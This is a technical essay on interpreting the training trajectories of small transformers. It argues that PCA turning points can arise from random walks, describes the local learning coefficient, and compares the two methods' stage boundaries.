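This measure uses all the components together, so it doesn't depend on the choice of axes, whereas the practical definition does because it relies on features in particular pairs of components. Researchers would need to fix the length of the stretch, the smoothing width and the two thresholds before looking at the curve. They could then apply the test at every step of several training runs, and to random curves to find out how often an apparent orbit occurs without any learning.

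Interpreting a form requires a separate comparison. One could mix Form 2 with the best-fitting centres from steps that fail the test, and show them all to people who don't know which is which. If repeated patterns really belong to Form 2, these people should find them much more often in Form 2 than in the other centres, including on a fresh set of probe inputs.

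## Turning points produced by random walks

A random walk is a path in which each step goes in a random direction, independent of the earlier steps. If the walk takes place in a space with many dimensions, its principal component scores are smooth waves, and plotting one against another gives a curve with rounded turns. This is the main objection to interpreting the turning points of a training curve, because a random walk produces similar turns even though it has no stages and no goal.

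The effect depends on the number of dimensions. In the online essay *the purposeful drunkard*, a five-dimensional walk looks haphazard when projected onto its first two components. With 500 dimensions, the projected walk moves steadily from left to right, first going down and then up. The essay also describes how such curves misled two researchers into thinking that a sampler, a program that explores a network's weights by random moves, was drifting in some hidden direction. They had plotted its top two components, and a simulated random walk later produced similar pictures.

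### Why the scores are cosines

Suppose a random walk has $n$ checkpoints and steps of length 1. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost exactly at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between checkpoints $s$ and $t$ is very close to $|t-s|$. These distances determine the shape of the projected curve, so all such walks give nearly the same picture.

For steps at right angles, the score $y_k$ on component $k$ satisfies

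$$\lambda_k^2\,\big(y_k(t)-y_k(t-1)\big) = \sum_{s\ge t} y_k(s) ,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the singular value. Subtracting this from the same equation for the next checkpoint gives

$$\lambda_k^2\,\big(y_k(t+1)-2y_k(t)+y_k(t-1)\big) = -y_k(t) .$$

The further a score is from zero, the more strongly it bends back. A vibrating string follows the same rule, and the solutions are sinusoids. The scores also average zero, which makes them level off at both ends of the run. Only cosines with a whole number of half-waves do that:

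$$y_k(t) \approx \frac{\sqrt{2n}}{\pi k}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \text{explained variance} = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2} .$$

PC1 is half a wave, PC2 is a full wave, and PC3 is one and a half waves. A plot of one sinusoid against another is called a Lissajous curve.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved this for long walks whose steps average zero and vary in many more directions than there are steps. In a test with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the simulated and predicted scores mostly differed by less than the width of the plotted lines. One formula in their proof divides by the total variance before centring, which is three times the correct value, but they then rescale the shares to add up to 1, so the final result is correct. Carroll and colleagues credit the continuous-time version to Hess's *Similarities between principal components of protein dynamics and random diffusion*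 (2000) and Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023).

### The vertex at the halfway checkpoint

Let $u = \pi t/n$ run from 0 to $\pi$ over the walk. If we rescale the first two scores to the same height, they are $x = \cos u$ and $y = \cos 2u$. Since $\cos 2u = 2\cos^2 u - 1$, the plot is the parabola

$$y = 2x^2 - 1 .$$

The curve's vertex is at $x=0$, which the walk reaches at the halfway checkpoint. That checkpoint differs from the others only in its position in the list.

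Protein researchers know this arch well. In *ED analysis*, a message to the mailing list of the simulation program GROMACS, Hess (2004) explained that a user's semicircular plot was a half cosine of height $A$ plotted against a full cosine of height $A/2$.

With the third component included, the scores at their natural relative amplitudes are $\cos u$, $\tfrac12\cos 2u$ and $\tfrac13\cos 3u$. At the halfway checkpoint, the planes look like this:

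| Plane | Shape of the curve | Centre of the osculating circle |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 and PC2 | Vertex | (0, 0) |
| PC2 and PC3 | Vertex | (0, 0) |
| PC1 and PC3 | Inflection point, with zero curvature | None |

In two of the three planes, the curve has a vertex at the same moment, and the centres agree because both are projections of the origin, which is the average of all the checkpoints. This centre would be a form, the shared centre that Hoogland and colleagues looked for in every plane, if the third plane had it too. No other checkpoint can give a form, because the parabola has only one vertex.

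Requiring a shared centre in all three planes is therefore a stronger test than looking for a single turn, and an ideal random walk fails it. But a researcher who accepts rough agreement between the centres is relying on only one plane to rule out a random walk.

### Smooth signals without a random walk

Data that aren't random can also have wave-like components. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, explains that signals which vary smoothly in time or space tend to have them. Very different datasets can therefore have similar components, and plots of one component against another often look meaningful. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) gives a related result, linking the components to waves whenever a system has the same statistics at every position.

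Small differences in timing have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all follow one bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, with neuron $i$ shifted by a small time $\tau_i$ and scaled by $a_i$:

$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t) .$$

When the data contain a single signal with varying delays, principal component analysis also finds a component shaped like the signal's derivative. The same thing happens when a network learns a single skill. If its outputs all follow the same S-shaped curve with slightly different delays, one component rises with the skill and another follows the curve's derivative, which peaks when learning is fastest. That peak is a turning point, but it falls in the middle of a stage rather than at a boundary between stages.

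### Learning one skill after another

The path (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) from the earlier three-checkpoint calculation is also a random walk, with two steps at right angles. The exact formula for a walk's variances is

$$\lambda_k^2 = \frac{1}{2-2\cos(\pi k/n)} .$$

With $n=3$ this gives 1 and 1/3, the same values as before. So when a network learns independent skills of equal size one after another, and each checkpoint adds one skill, its principal components are exactly those of a random walk. Although the network does learn the skills in sequence, the shape of the curve isn't evidence of that, because a random walk produces the same shape.

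Suppose a network learns three skills, A, B and C, in turn, with many evenly spaced checkpoints during each. By symmetry, PC2 changes in one direction during A, stays flat during B and changes back during C. A smoothed version of PC2 turns halfway through B, when no skill is starting or ending. The boundaries between skills are still visible as two corners in the plane of PC1 and PC2 if the checkpoints are close together and the smoothing is light.

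A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* defends the turning points on different grounds. The commenter argues that in a process with stages, PC1 tends to become a "developmental clock" and PC2 turns near the midpoint of development, which may be far from the midpoint of training time. The commenter also conjectures that higher components divide development further and help to locate its stages, but had only a partial proof and advised readers to treat the idea with caution. Even if PC1 does act as a clock, the example with three skills shows that the midpoint of development can fall inside a stage.

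### Comparing the explained variances

The walk's explained variances are close to those of the two small transformers, in per cent:

| | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with equal steps | 61 | 15 | 7 | 83 |
| Random walk whose steps halve in length midway | 66 | 13 | 6 | 84 |
| Language model | 56 | 15 | 7 | 78 |
| Regression model | 65 | 8 | 5 | 78 |

The language model's shares of variance look like those of a random walk with some noise added. If 8 per cent of the variance were noise spread thinly over thousands of components, a walk would give 56, 14 and 6 per cent for the first three components. The regression model's second component is too small for a random walk without drift. Adding a steady drift makes PC1 larger relative to the rest, and a walk with a suitable drift and 12 per cent noise would give about 65, 9 and 4 per cent.

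Each fit adjusts one or two numbers to match only three shares, so these fits are easy to get and don't show that the networks moved at random. The shares also contain no information about when anything happened, and they would be the same if each network had learned a long list of equal, unrelated skills.

But the comparison does weaken one argument for essential dynamics. Three components explain 83 per cent of the variance in a random walk, so the fact that three explain 78 per cent in training is weak evidence that training has a simple, low-dimensional structure. Another commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* points out that the first component's share tends to be at least 61 per cent, however few or many dimensions the walk has.

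### Weight trajectories of real networks

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their walk with the weights of two image classifiers. One was a linear model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The other was ResNet-50-v2, which has about 25 million weights and was trained for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet collection. They recorded the weights at every step for 1,500 steps at the start, middle and end of training, and at every hundredth step over the whole run. They reduced the ResNet's weights to 30,000 random combinations to make the analysis feasible.

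The variances of the ResNet's principal components generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, especially at the end of training. Its plots from the middle of training strongly resembled Lissajous curves. The linear model matched a random walk less well. It moved in a more consistent direction than a walk at the beginning, and noise dominated its higher components by the end.

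The ResNet was learning, since it ended up classifying 71 per cent of its validation images correctly, so a projection can look like a random walk even when the network is improving. The weights may contain a lot of movement that barely affects the outputs, so their resemblance to a random walk doesn't show how closely the same network's outputs would resemble one.

Smooth turns can also appear after learning has finished. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein modelled this as a walk in a bowl-shaped valley, where each step pulls the network back towards the bottom by a fraction $\alpha$ of its distance:

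$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t .$$

Here $\xi_t$ is a random step. Starting from the bottom of the valley, the path looks like an ordinary random walk for about $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps. With $\alpha = 0.001$ that is 500 steps, enough to produce the usual arch. After that, the network wanders at an almost constant distance of $1/\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$ step lengths from the bottom, or about 22. In a high-dimensional space it almost never returns to the bottom. The flattest directions of the valley dominate the projection because the pull toward the bottom is weakest there.

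This also affects the evidence for forms. Hoogland and colleagues took a nearly constant distance from a point as a sign that the network was circling it. Noise around a minimum also produces a nearly constant distance from a point the network never reaches.

### The cosine test for proteins

Protein researchers turned the problem into a test. The cosine content of a score $y_k$ over a simulation of length $T$ is

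$$c_k = \frac{2}{T}\,\frac{\Big(\int_0^T \cos(\pi k t/T)\,y_k(t)\,dt\Big)^2}{\int_0^T y_k(t)^2\,dt} .$$

The cosine content is 1 for a perfect cosine of the expected frequency and 0 for a score that contains none of that cosine. A value near 1 suggests that the simulation stopped too early. Schultze (2021) describes the resemblance to cosines as a "very powerful criterion" for judging whether a simulation has converged.

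High cosine content does not prove that a path is only noise. Because short simulations often have cosine-shaped components, some researchers suggested that a protein's short-term motion is little more than noise. Palese (2015), in *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis*, examined that suggestion with simulations of a copper-carrying protein designed to have high cosine content. There is more reason for caution with networks, because the path through (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) has perfectly cosine-shaped scores even though every step is learning.

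A low cosine content doesn't rule out a random walk either. If a long walk's steps halve in length midway, the cosine content falls to about 0.91 for PC1 and 0.63 for PC2, and the turn in PC2 moves from 50 per cent of the way through the run to about 36 per cent. Training often slows down like this. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the steps of a linear regression model shrank exponentially, and that a random walk with steps shrinking at the same rate gave very similar plots.

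### Telling a training run from a walk

Hoogland and colleagues treat Lissajous curves as the null hypothesis and accept that a turning point alone is not enough evidence of an important event. They also warn against dismissing every curve that looks like a Lissajous curve, because a single wave-like stage may take up so much of the variance that it hides the other stages in a plot of two components. Plotting each score against time makes this easier to see. They compared the first four scores of both transformers with those of a simulated random walk with 10,000 dimensions and 5,000 steps, and found that many of the networks' scores resembled the walk's only during certain stages.

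Their simulated walk had steps of constant average size, so some of the difference could come from training slowing down. A fairer comparison allows for steps of any length. If the step into checkpoint $t$ has length $a_t$ and all steps are at right angles, then

$$\lambda_k^2\,\big(y_k(t)-y_k(t-1)\big) = a_t^2\sum_{s\ge t}y_k(s) .$$

A score can turn only where the scores after it add up to zero. A classical theorem by Charles Sturm then implies that, for any step lengths, PC1 never turns before the end, PC2 turns once, and PC3 turns twice, once on each side of PC2's turn.

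The regression model doesn't follow this pattern. When Hoogland and colleagues checked their forms, they found PC1 near a turning point at steps 34,500 and 168,900. This is good evidence that the regression curve is more than a random walk that slows down, though it doesn't show that the turning points are stage boundaries.

The language model's trajectory is harder to distinguish from a random walk. PC1 is not near a turning point at either of the model's forms. PC2 and PC3 are both near turning points at step 7,000, and PC3 is near another at step 17,700. A random walk with shrinking steps could roughly match this pattern if PC3's first turning point came slightly before PC2's.

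Simulation could help to settle whether the turning points come from a random walk. A researcher could randomly flip the sign of each recorded change between checkpoints, add the changes up again and repeat the analysis, including the smoothing. This keeps every step length but removes any consistent direction. A few hundred repetitions would show how often a random walk produces turns as sharp and as well aligned as the real ones. The comparison has to allow for principal components that swap order or change sign, which Shields (2026) also describes in climate data.

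Randomising the scores after the projection would not work as well. *A statistically robust framework for detecting and classifying hysteresis patterns* (2026) uses a similar method for loops in astronomical data. It keeps the strength of each frequency in two measured series but scrambles their relative timing. With principal component scores, the analysis creates the fixed timing between $\cos u$ and $\cos 2u$, so a random walk could look significant.

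An even simpler test is to change which checkpoints are analysed. An equal-step walk turns at the halfway checkpoint of the analysed stretch, so cutting a 50,000-step run to its first 30,000 steps moves the turn from step 25,000 to step 15,000. If the network finishes learning A and then starts B, the turn stays at the change from A to B, however much of B the analysis includes. Thinning out the early or late checkpoints is a similar test.

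The order of the changes between checkpoints also helps distinguish a real turning point from one produced by a random walk. Suppose a network learns A over 50 checkpoints and B over the next 50. Its two components explain about 80 and 20 per cent of the variance. Shuffling the 100 changes mixes the two skills together, so the path becomes nearly straight and PC1 explains about 99 per cent. A random walk would look much the same after shuffling. Shuffling the checkpoints themselves would be a poor test, because it removes each checkpoint's dependence on the one before, and even a random walk would look highly structured by comparison. Jitter complicates the test, because a network that overshoots and corrects itself will seem to wander much further once its changes are out of order. Shuffling blocks of consecutive changes reduces this problem.

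Another option is to apply principal component analysis to the changes in the outputs between neighbouring checkpoints. *Structural coarse-graining enables noise-robust functional connectivity and reveals hidden inter-subject variability* (2026), a study of brain signals, simulates independent random walks and finds misleading correlations between them that fade only slowly as more walks are added. The correlations between the walks' steps have the spectrum expected of pure noise. In a training run, a direction that stood out from this spectrum would be one in which the network kept moving. However, the changes contain proportionally more noise than the outputs do.

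These tests can show that a curve is not a random walk, but they can't show what happened at a turn. To learn that, researchers need a measurement that doesn't come from the projection. Carroll and colleagues say they trust the turning points in their plots only because these match a separate trend in the networks' loss on regression rules outside the training set.

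## Agreement with stage boundaries from the learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC), which they compute from the weights and the loss without using principal components. They placed a boundary wherever the LLC temporarily stopped changing. If the projected curve circled a point in function space (which they call a form) near the end of a stage, they took that as further evidence for the boundary.

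### What the coefficient measures

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, the statistician Sumio Watanabe's theory of models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Take weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1} .$$

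The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a second geometric quantity called the multiplicity, which is 1 in simple cases.

With one weight and the loss $w^2$, the weights that satisfy $w^2 \le \epsilon$ fill an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. With $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. If the weight has no effect on the loss, the length doesn't shrink and the LLC is 0. When the loss is a sum of separate terms like these, their contributions to the LLC add up.

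| Loss near the minimum | LLC |
|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2$ | 3/2 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$, with $w_3$ unused | 1 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^4+w_3^4$ | 1 |
| $w_1^4+w_2^4$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | 1/4 |

A lower LLC means a more degenerate loss and, in this theory, a simpler model. The LLC doesn't measure how steep a valley is, since $100w^2$ and $w^2$ both have an LLC of 1/2. It also distinguishes cases that second derivatives cannot, such as the last two rows, where every second derivative at the origin is zero but the LLCs differ by a factor of two.

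### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can calculate these volumes for a real network. Lau and colleagues, who introduced the estimator in 2023, start from a checkpoint's weights $w^*$, explore the weights around them at random, and measure how much worse the loss is there on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big) .$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The average is over weights drawn with probability proportional to

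$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big) ,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of a pull back towards the checkpoint. Without the pull, a loss of $aw^2$ gives an average excess of $1/(2n\beta)$ and an estimate of 1/2 for any positive $a$, and $aw^4$ gives 1/4, which matches the theory.

The sampler takes small steps down the slope of the loss, adding random noise each time. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps from each checkpoint. For the regression model, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000. They tuned the settings by hand and by grid search, because bad settings can make the estimates diverge, fail to settle, or turn negative when a chain moves to lower loss. They also reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, which gives a smoother curve.

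The pull brings back some dependence on steepness. With it, a quadratic direction $aw^2$ contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{a}{a+\gamma/(2n\beta)} .$$

At the language model's settings of $\gamma = 100$ and $n\beta = 21.7$, a direction with $a = 2.3$ contributes only 1/4, the same as a true quartic, and flatter directions contribute less. This is probably one reason the estimates are so small. If every direction were quadratic, the LLC of a model with 3,355,016 weights would be about 1.68 million, but the estimate rises by only 58 over all of training. A falling estimate could therefore mean that the loss has become more degenerate, or only that some directions have become less steep.

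A bigger gap between theory and practice is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The sampler can then simply walk downhill. If the loss near the checkpoint were a plain slope with gradient $g$, the estimate would be

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2\|g\|^2}{\gamma} ,$$

so a slope pushes the estimate down. A stronger pull reduces this effect but increases the dependence on steepness.

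In practice, Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training once the pull was strong enough, and earlier experiments on small autoencoders gave sensible results away from minima. They admit in the first version of their paper that the method "goes beyond what is justified by the theoretical foundations". Carroll and colleagues, who applied the same estimator to their regression transformers, also note that their checkpoints may not be local minima.

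### From an LLC curve to stages

The reason for looking at pauses comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose a Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it as examples arrive. For a region around a local minimum $w^*$, Watanabe's formula for the free energy is roughly

$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n ,$$

and belief concentrates in the region where $F_n$ is lowest. With few examples, a simple region can win even if its loss is higher. As $n$ grows, the first term takes over and the belief jumps to a region with lower loss and a higher LLC. If the second region has a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 10 higher, for instance, the jump comes at about 9,100 examples. Between jumps the LLC stays constant, so a flat stretch separates one stage from the next.

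Gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating, and Hoogland and colleagues present the connection between them as an analogy. They expected the jumps to become gradual in larger models, with only brief pauses between them.

To find the pauses, they fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and calculated its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time. A boundary is a step where this slope is zero or nearly zero. At a peak or trough, the slope crosses zero. If the LLC rises, slows down and rises again, the slope approaches zero without reaching it, so they set a tolerance and took the flattest point within it as the boundary.

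The result depends on the smoothing, the tolerance, the checkpoint spacing and the use of log time. The tolerance and log time affect only the near-pauses, because a peak in log time is also a peak in ordinary time. Four of the eight published boundaries are peaks or troughs (steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model, and 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model). The other four depend on the tolerance.

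### Stages of the language model

Hoogland and colleagues labelled the language model's stages LM1 to LM5.

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences of tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
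| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |

Several measurements change together at step 900, when the model's predictions come closest to bigram frequencies. Until then, deleting its positional embedding, the weights that encode where each token is in the text, barely changes the loss. Afterwards, deleting it raises the loss more and more. The model needs positions to learn n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ tokens. For example, its vocabulary splits "Linux" into "L", "in" and "ux", so predicting "ux" takes more than knowing that the previous token is "in". During LM2, the model's advantage on common sequences of three and four tokens over ordinary text cut to the same length grows to several times its starting value.

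In LM3, two heads in the first layer begin to attend strongly to the previous token, as induction heads require, and in LM4 two heads in the second layer become induction heads. Near the start of LM2, thousands of steps earlier, the second-layer heads had already begun reading from the parts of the network that first-layer heads write to. A stage boundary can therefore come well after a mechanism has started to form.

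The LLC falls by only 1.57 in LM3, and Hoogland and colleagues don't know why. If the slope formula above held, a gradient that grew from zero to a length of 0.58 would be enough to cause the whole fall, even if the model did not become simpler. The fall also comes just before a visible bump in the loss curve, so the slope may well be changing at that point. Checking the gradient at these checkpoints would take little compute. The fall isn't specific to one run, because LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs with different random seeds. In three of those runs, LM5 split into further stages.

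### Stages of the regression model

The regression model's stages are LR1 to LR5.

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicting from the average rule, which is zero |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse on large inputs, output weights collapse |
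| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

In-context learning develops unevenly during LR2. When the model first improves on the early examples in a sequence, it temporarily gets worse on the later ones. From about step 23,000, the gain from the fourth example to the eighth stops growing, but the gain from the first to the fourth keeps growing until training ends.

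LR3 and LR4 make the best case for the LLC, because the LLC changes a lot in these stages while the loss hardly changes. When one of the model's shrinking normalisation weights reaches zero, some weights in the next layer no longer affect the output, and each of these frees a direction that may have contributed 1/2 to the LLC. A fall of 44.1 would correspond to about 88 quadratic directions becoming unused. Some attention heads also settle on fixed positions regardless of the input, which can also free directions. Hoogland and colleagues treat these explanations as intuition, since they hold exactly only if the weights are exactly zero, and other causes may contribute.

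Theory doesn't fully explain the stages in which the local learning coefficient falls while the loss stays constant. The fall lowers the free energy, but an ideal Bayesian learner wouldn't have settled in the more complex region to begin with.

All five regression stages appeared in all five runs, with little variation. The change in LR5 is small compared with the sampling noise. Repeating the estimates with different random noise gave a standard deviation of 4.2 on average, more than the rise of 3.56. (Using the same noise at every checkpoint should make differences between checkpoints more reliable than this figure suggests.)

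### Comparing boundaries with forms

The next table pairs each LLC boundary with the form that Hoogland and colleagues listed for the stage ending at that boundary. The exception is the language model's form at step 7,000, which the table pairs with the boundary they said it supports.

| Model | LLC boundary | Type of pause | Form | Form divided by boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | Near-pause | None | |
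| Language | 6,500 | Peak | 7,000 | 1.08 |
| Language | 8,500 | Trough | None | |
| Language | 17,000 | Near-pause | 17,700 | 1.04 |
| Regression | 1,000 | Near-pause | 2,500 | 2.50 |
| Regression | 40,000 | Peak | 34,500 | 0.86 |
| Regression | 126,000 | Near-pause | 106,100 | 0.84 |
| Regression | 320,000 | Trough | 168,900 | 0.53 |

If a boundary and a form match when the later time is at most 1.2 times the earlier, four of the eight boundaries match a form and four of the six forms match a boundary. Hoogland and colleagues count five matches because they include the form at step 2,500. Heavy smoothing could explain part of the delay at step 2,500, but it can't explain why the form at step 106,100 comes 19,900 steps before its boundary. The regression model's LLC checkpoints were at most about 5,000 steps apart, so that gap spans roughly four of them.

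The ranges of influence, the periods when the network supposedly circles each form, don't improve the agreement between the two methods. None of the five boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues regard as supported is strictly inside the range of its form. The range for the language model's second form starts at 17,500, after the boundary at 17,000. The range for the third regression form ends at 125,000, just before the boundary at 126,000. The boundaries at 6,500 and 40,000 lie exactly on the edge of a range.

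The language model's first form ranges from 6,500 to 10,000, so it also covers the boundary at 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues rightly don't count it as support for both boundaries. The LLC rises before the first boundary, falls between the two, and rises again after the second, and one form can't show that there are two changes there.

### The candidate boundary at step 220,000

The fourth regression form is far from the boundary at step 320,000. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may belong to a smaller stage within LR4. When they loosened the tolerance, near-pauses appeared at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000, and the last would divide LR4 in two.

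This doesn't help much, because the form at 168,900 comes well before 220,000 and its range of influence ends at 190,000. On a log scale, the form is near the midpoint (about 166,500) between the boundary at 126,000 and the candidate at 220,000, so it isn't close to either.

The looser tolerance also makes the other matches less impressive. With eight boundaries instead of four, a form picked at random would usually be close to one of them. If distance from the nearest boundary is scored from 0 at a boundary to 1 halfway between two, random times average 0.5. The four regression forms, in order of time, score 0.91, 0.53, 0.76 and 0.95 on a log scale. So with the extra boundaries included, the forms are further from the boundaries than random times tend to be. The candidate at 220,000 may still be a real change, since the collapse of normalisation weights spreads to earlier layers around then,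 but the form is poor evidence for it.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Hoogland and colleagues didn't calculate how often forms would land near boundaries by chance. We can estimate this roughly by assuming that forms are equally likely at any point on a log scale from step 500 to the end of the range they searched (about step 20,000 for the language model and 320,000 for the regression model).

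For the language model, a random time has about a 16 per cent chance of falling as close to a boundary as the less closely matched of the two forms. The chance that two random times both do so is about 3 per cent. For the regression model, the chance that at least two of four random times match boundaries as well as the forms at 34,500 and 106,100 is about 16 per cent.

The language result is suggestive, but 3 per cent probably overstates the evidence. The cut-offs come from the published matches, and the search stopped soon after the boundary at 17,000, so a form later in training couldn't count against the method. Hoogland and colleagues describe finding the LLC boundaries first and then looking for forms, and they don't say that they located the forms without knowing where the boundaries were. Turning points also aren't random times, because even a random walk spaces them in a regular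 pattern.

More training runs would test the agreement better than any calculation of this kind. Hoogland and colleagues list forms for one language run and one of their five regression runs, and report that the boundaries shift slightly from run to run. If forms and boundaries have a common cause, a run with a later boundary should also have a later form. Someone could check this with the existing regression runs, using a procedure for finding forms that is fixed in advance.

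### What other measurements support

The best-confirmed boundary in the language model is at step 900, where the bigram, positional and n-gram measurements all change. The same changes happened at the same step in a separate one-layer model. Essential dynamics shows no form there. Only 90 of the 5,000 saved checkpoints come from the first 900 steps, and the smoothing was heavy, so the method as Hoogland and colleagues used it was unlikely to find this boundary.

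The LLC has a problem in the one-layer model too, because not every boundary comes with a known change in what the model can do. The LLC estimate peaks at about step 400 and then falls, which makes step 900 the second boundary. Hoogland and colleagues didn't investigate the fall, and they link no change in behaviour to the first boundary.

In the regression model, the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are visible in the loss curve, so neither method is needed to find them. The boundary at step 126,000 is a better test because the loss curve doesn't show it. The only form near it comes almost 20,000 steps early. Hoogland and colleagues report, however, that the LLC's stages line up closely with stages in measurements of how narrowly each attention head concentrates its attention.

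They also compared the LLC with the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and with its trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues. These curvature measures begin to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC is still rising, and begin to rise again at about step 120,000, while the LLC is falling. If the LLC estimates mostly reflected steepness, they would move with the curvature measures more consistently, so this comparison eases the earlier worry about the pull, at least for the regression model.

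The first version of the paper reports that the Hessian reveals two of the four regression boundaries. The later version describes the same rise and fall in curvature but says it reveals only one. Evidently, deciding whether a boundary is "revealed" takes some judgement, as does matching forms to boundaries by eye.

Curvature can be informative in other models. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracks a transformer as it learns to predict line breaks, which requires counting characters. During that transition, the loss briefly has a direction of negative curvature, as it would if the network were leaving a saddle point. A single summary such as the trace could easily fail to show such a direction.

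### Why the two methods can disagree

For squared error there is an exact link between the loss and distances in function space. If $f^*$ is the list of correct answers on the probe inputs and $f_w$ is the network's list of outputs, then, up to a constant factor,

$$\ell_n(w) = \|f_w - f^*\|^2 .$$

All weights with the same loss therefore produce outputs on the same sphere around $f^*$. A path of weights $w(t)$ stays close to a surface of constant loss exactly to the extent that its outputs stay close to the corresponding sphere. Hoogland and colleagues use this to connect the geometry of the weights, which the LLC measures, with the geometry of the outputs, which essential dynamics records.

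The link is weaker than it looks, because it involves the sphere around the correct answers, and a form is a different point from the correct answers. It also doesn't apply exactly to either experiment, because the language model's loss isn't a squared error and the regression model's training loss didn't include most of its recorded outputs.

Even when the equation holds, neither method's result determines the other's. Suppose two networks each have one weight $w$, one output and a correct answer of 0. The first outputs $w$, so its loss is $w^2$ and its LLC is 1/2. The second outputs $w^2$, so its loss is $w^4$ and its LLC is 1/4. Both networks' outputs can fall from 1 to 0 on the same schedule, so their projected curves would be identical.

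Conversely, a turning point can appear in function space without any change in degeneracy. In ordinary linear regression with more examples than weights, the loss is a quadratic bowl with the same shape everywhere, and its LLC is half the number of weights. But gradient descent learns the steep directions of the bowl before the shallow ones, so the path of the outputs can bend sharply.

The two methods don't have to agree mathematically, so close agreement across many runs would be evidence that both respond to stages of learning. For the same reason, the absence of a form at an LLC boundary doesn't refute that boundary. The LLC boundaries currently have much better support, since they recur across seeds and several coincide with changes that other measurements confirm.

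### How the paper changed

The first version of Hoogland and colleagues' paper, from February 2024, presents the LLC and essential dynamics as two methods for discovering stages. A workshop abstract from the same team later that year, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* (Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues), mentions only the LLC.

The current version of the full paper keeps all eight boundaries at the same steps and gives the same main account of each stage. It drops essential dynamics, including the forms, the projected curves and the table of smaller stages that used forms as evidence. Hoogland and colleagues don't explain the removal, but they now cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's work on random walks on why loss landscapes are difficult to study with dimensionality reduction. The evidence for the LLC stages now includes five runs of the language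 model instead of one.

The claims also became more modest. An intermediate title used "drives" to link degeneracy to development. The journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), uses "and" instead and calls the evidence for a link "suggestive".

Later work has built on the LLC stages more than it has tested them. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) measures an LLC for individual attention heads and uses LM1 to LM5 as the background for its plots. It also adds skip n-grams, which are patterns with gaps between the tokens, to the description of LM2. Carroll and colleagues estimated LLCs for a larger regression transformer trained on a different schedule, and used the regression stages from the original study, including the late "collapse", to help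 interpret their results. Both projects share researchers with the original study, so a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence that the stages are general.

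## Projecting many training runs together

A single training run gives one curve, which isn't enough to tell which bends would appear in any run and which reflect what that network learned. Carroll and colleagues trained 24 networks on versions of the same task and projected all the checkpoints onto one set of components, a method they call joint trajectory PCA. In some of the resulting curves, a network approaches one solution to the task and then moves to another.

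### One set of axes for every run

Analysing each run separately would give curves that are hard to compare, because every run would have its own components, its own average and its own arbitrary signs. The joint method first stacks the 2,203 checkpoints from each of the 24 runs into one matrix with 52,872 rows. Subtracting a single average row $\bar f$ and fitting a single set of components $V$ gives each run $M$ its own curve on shared axes:

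$$\gamma_M(t) = \big(f_M(t) - \bar f\,\big)\,V .$$

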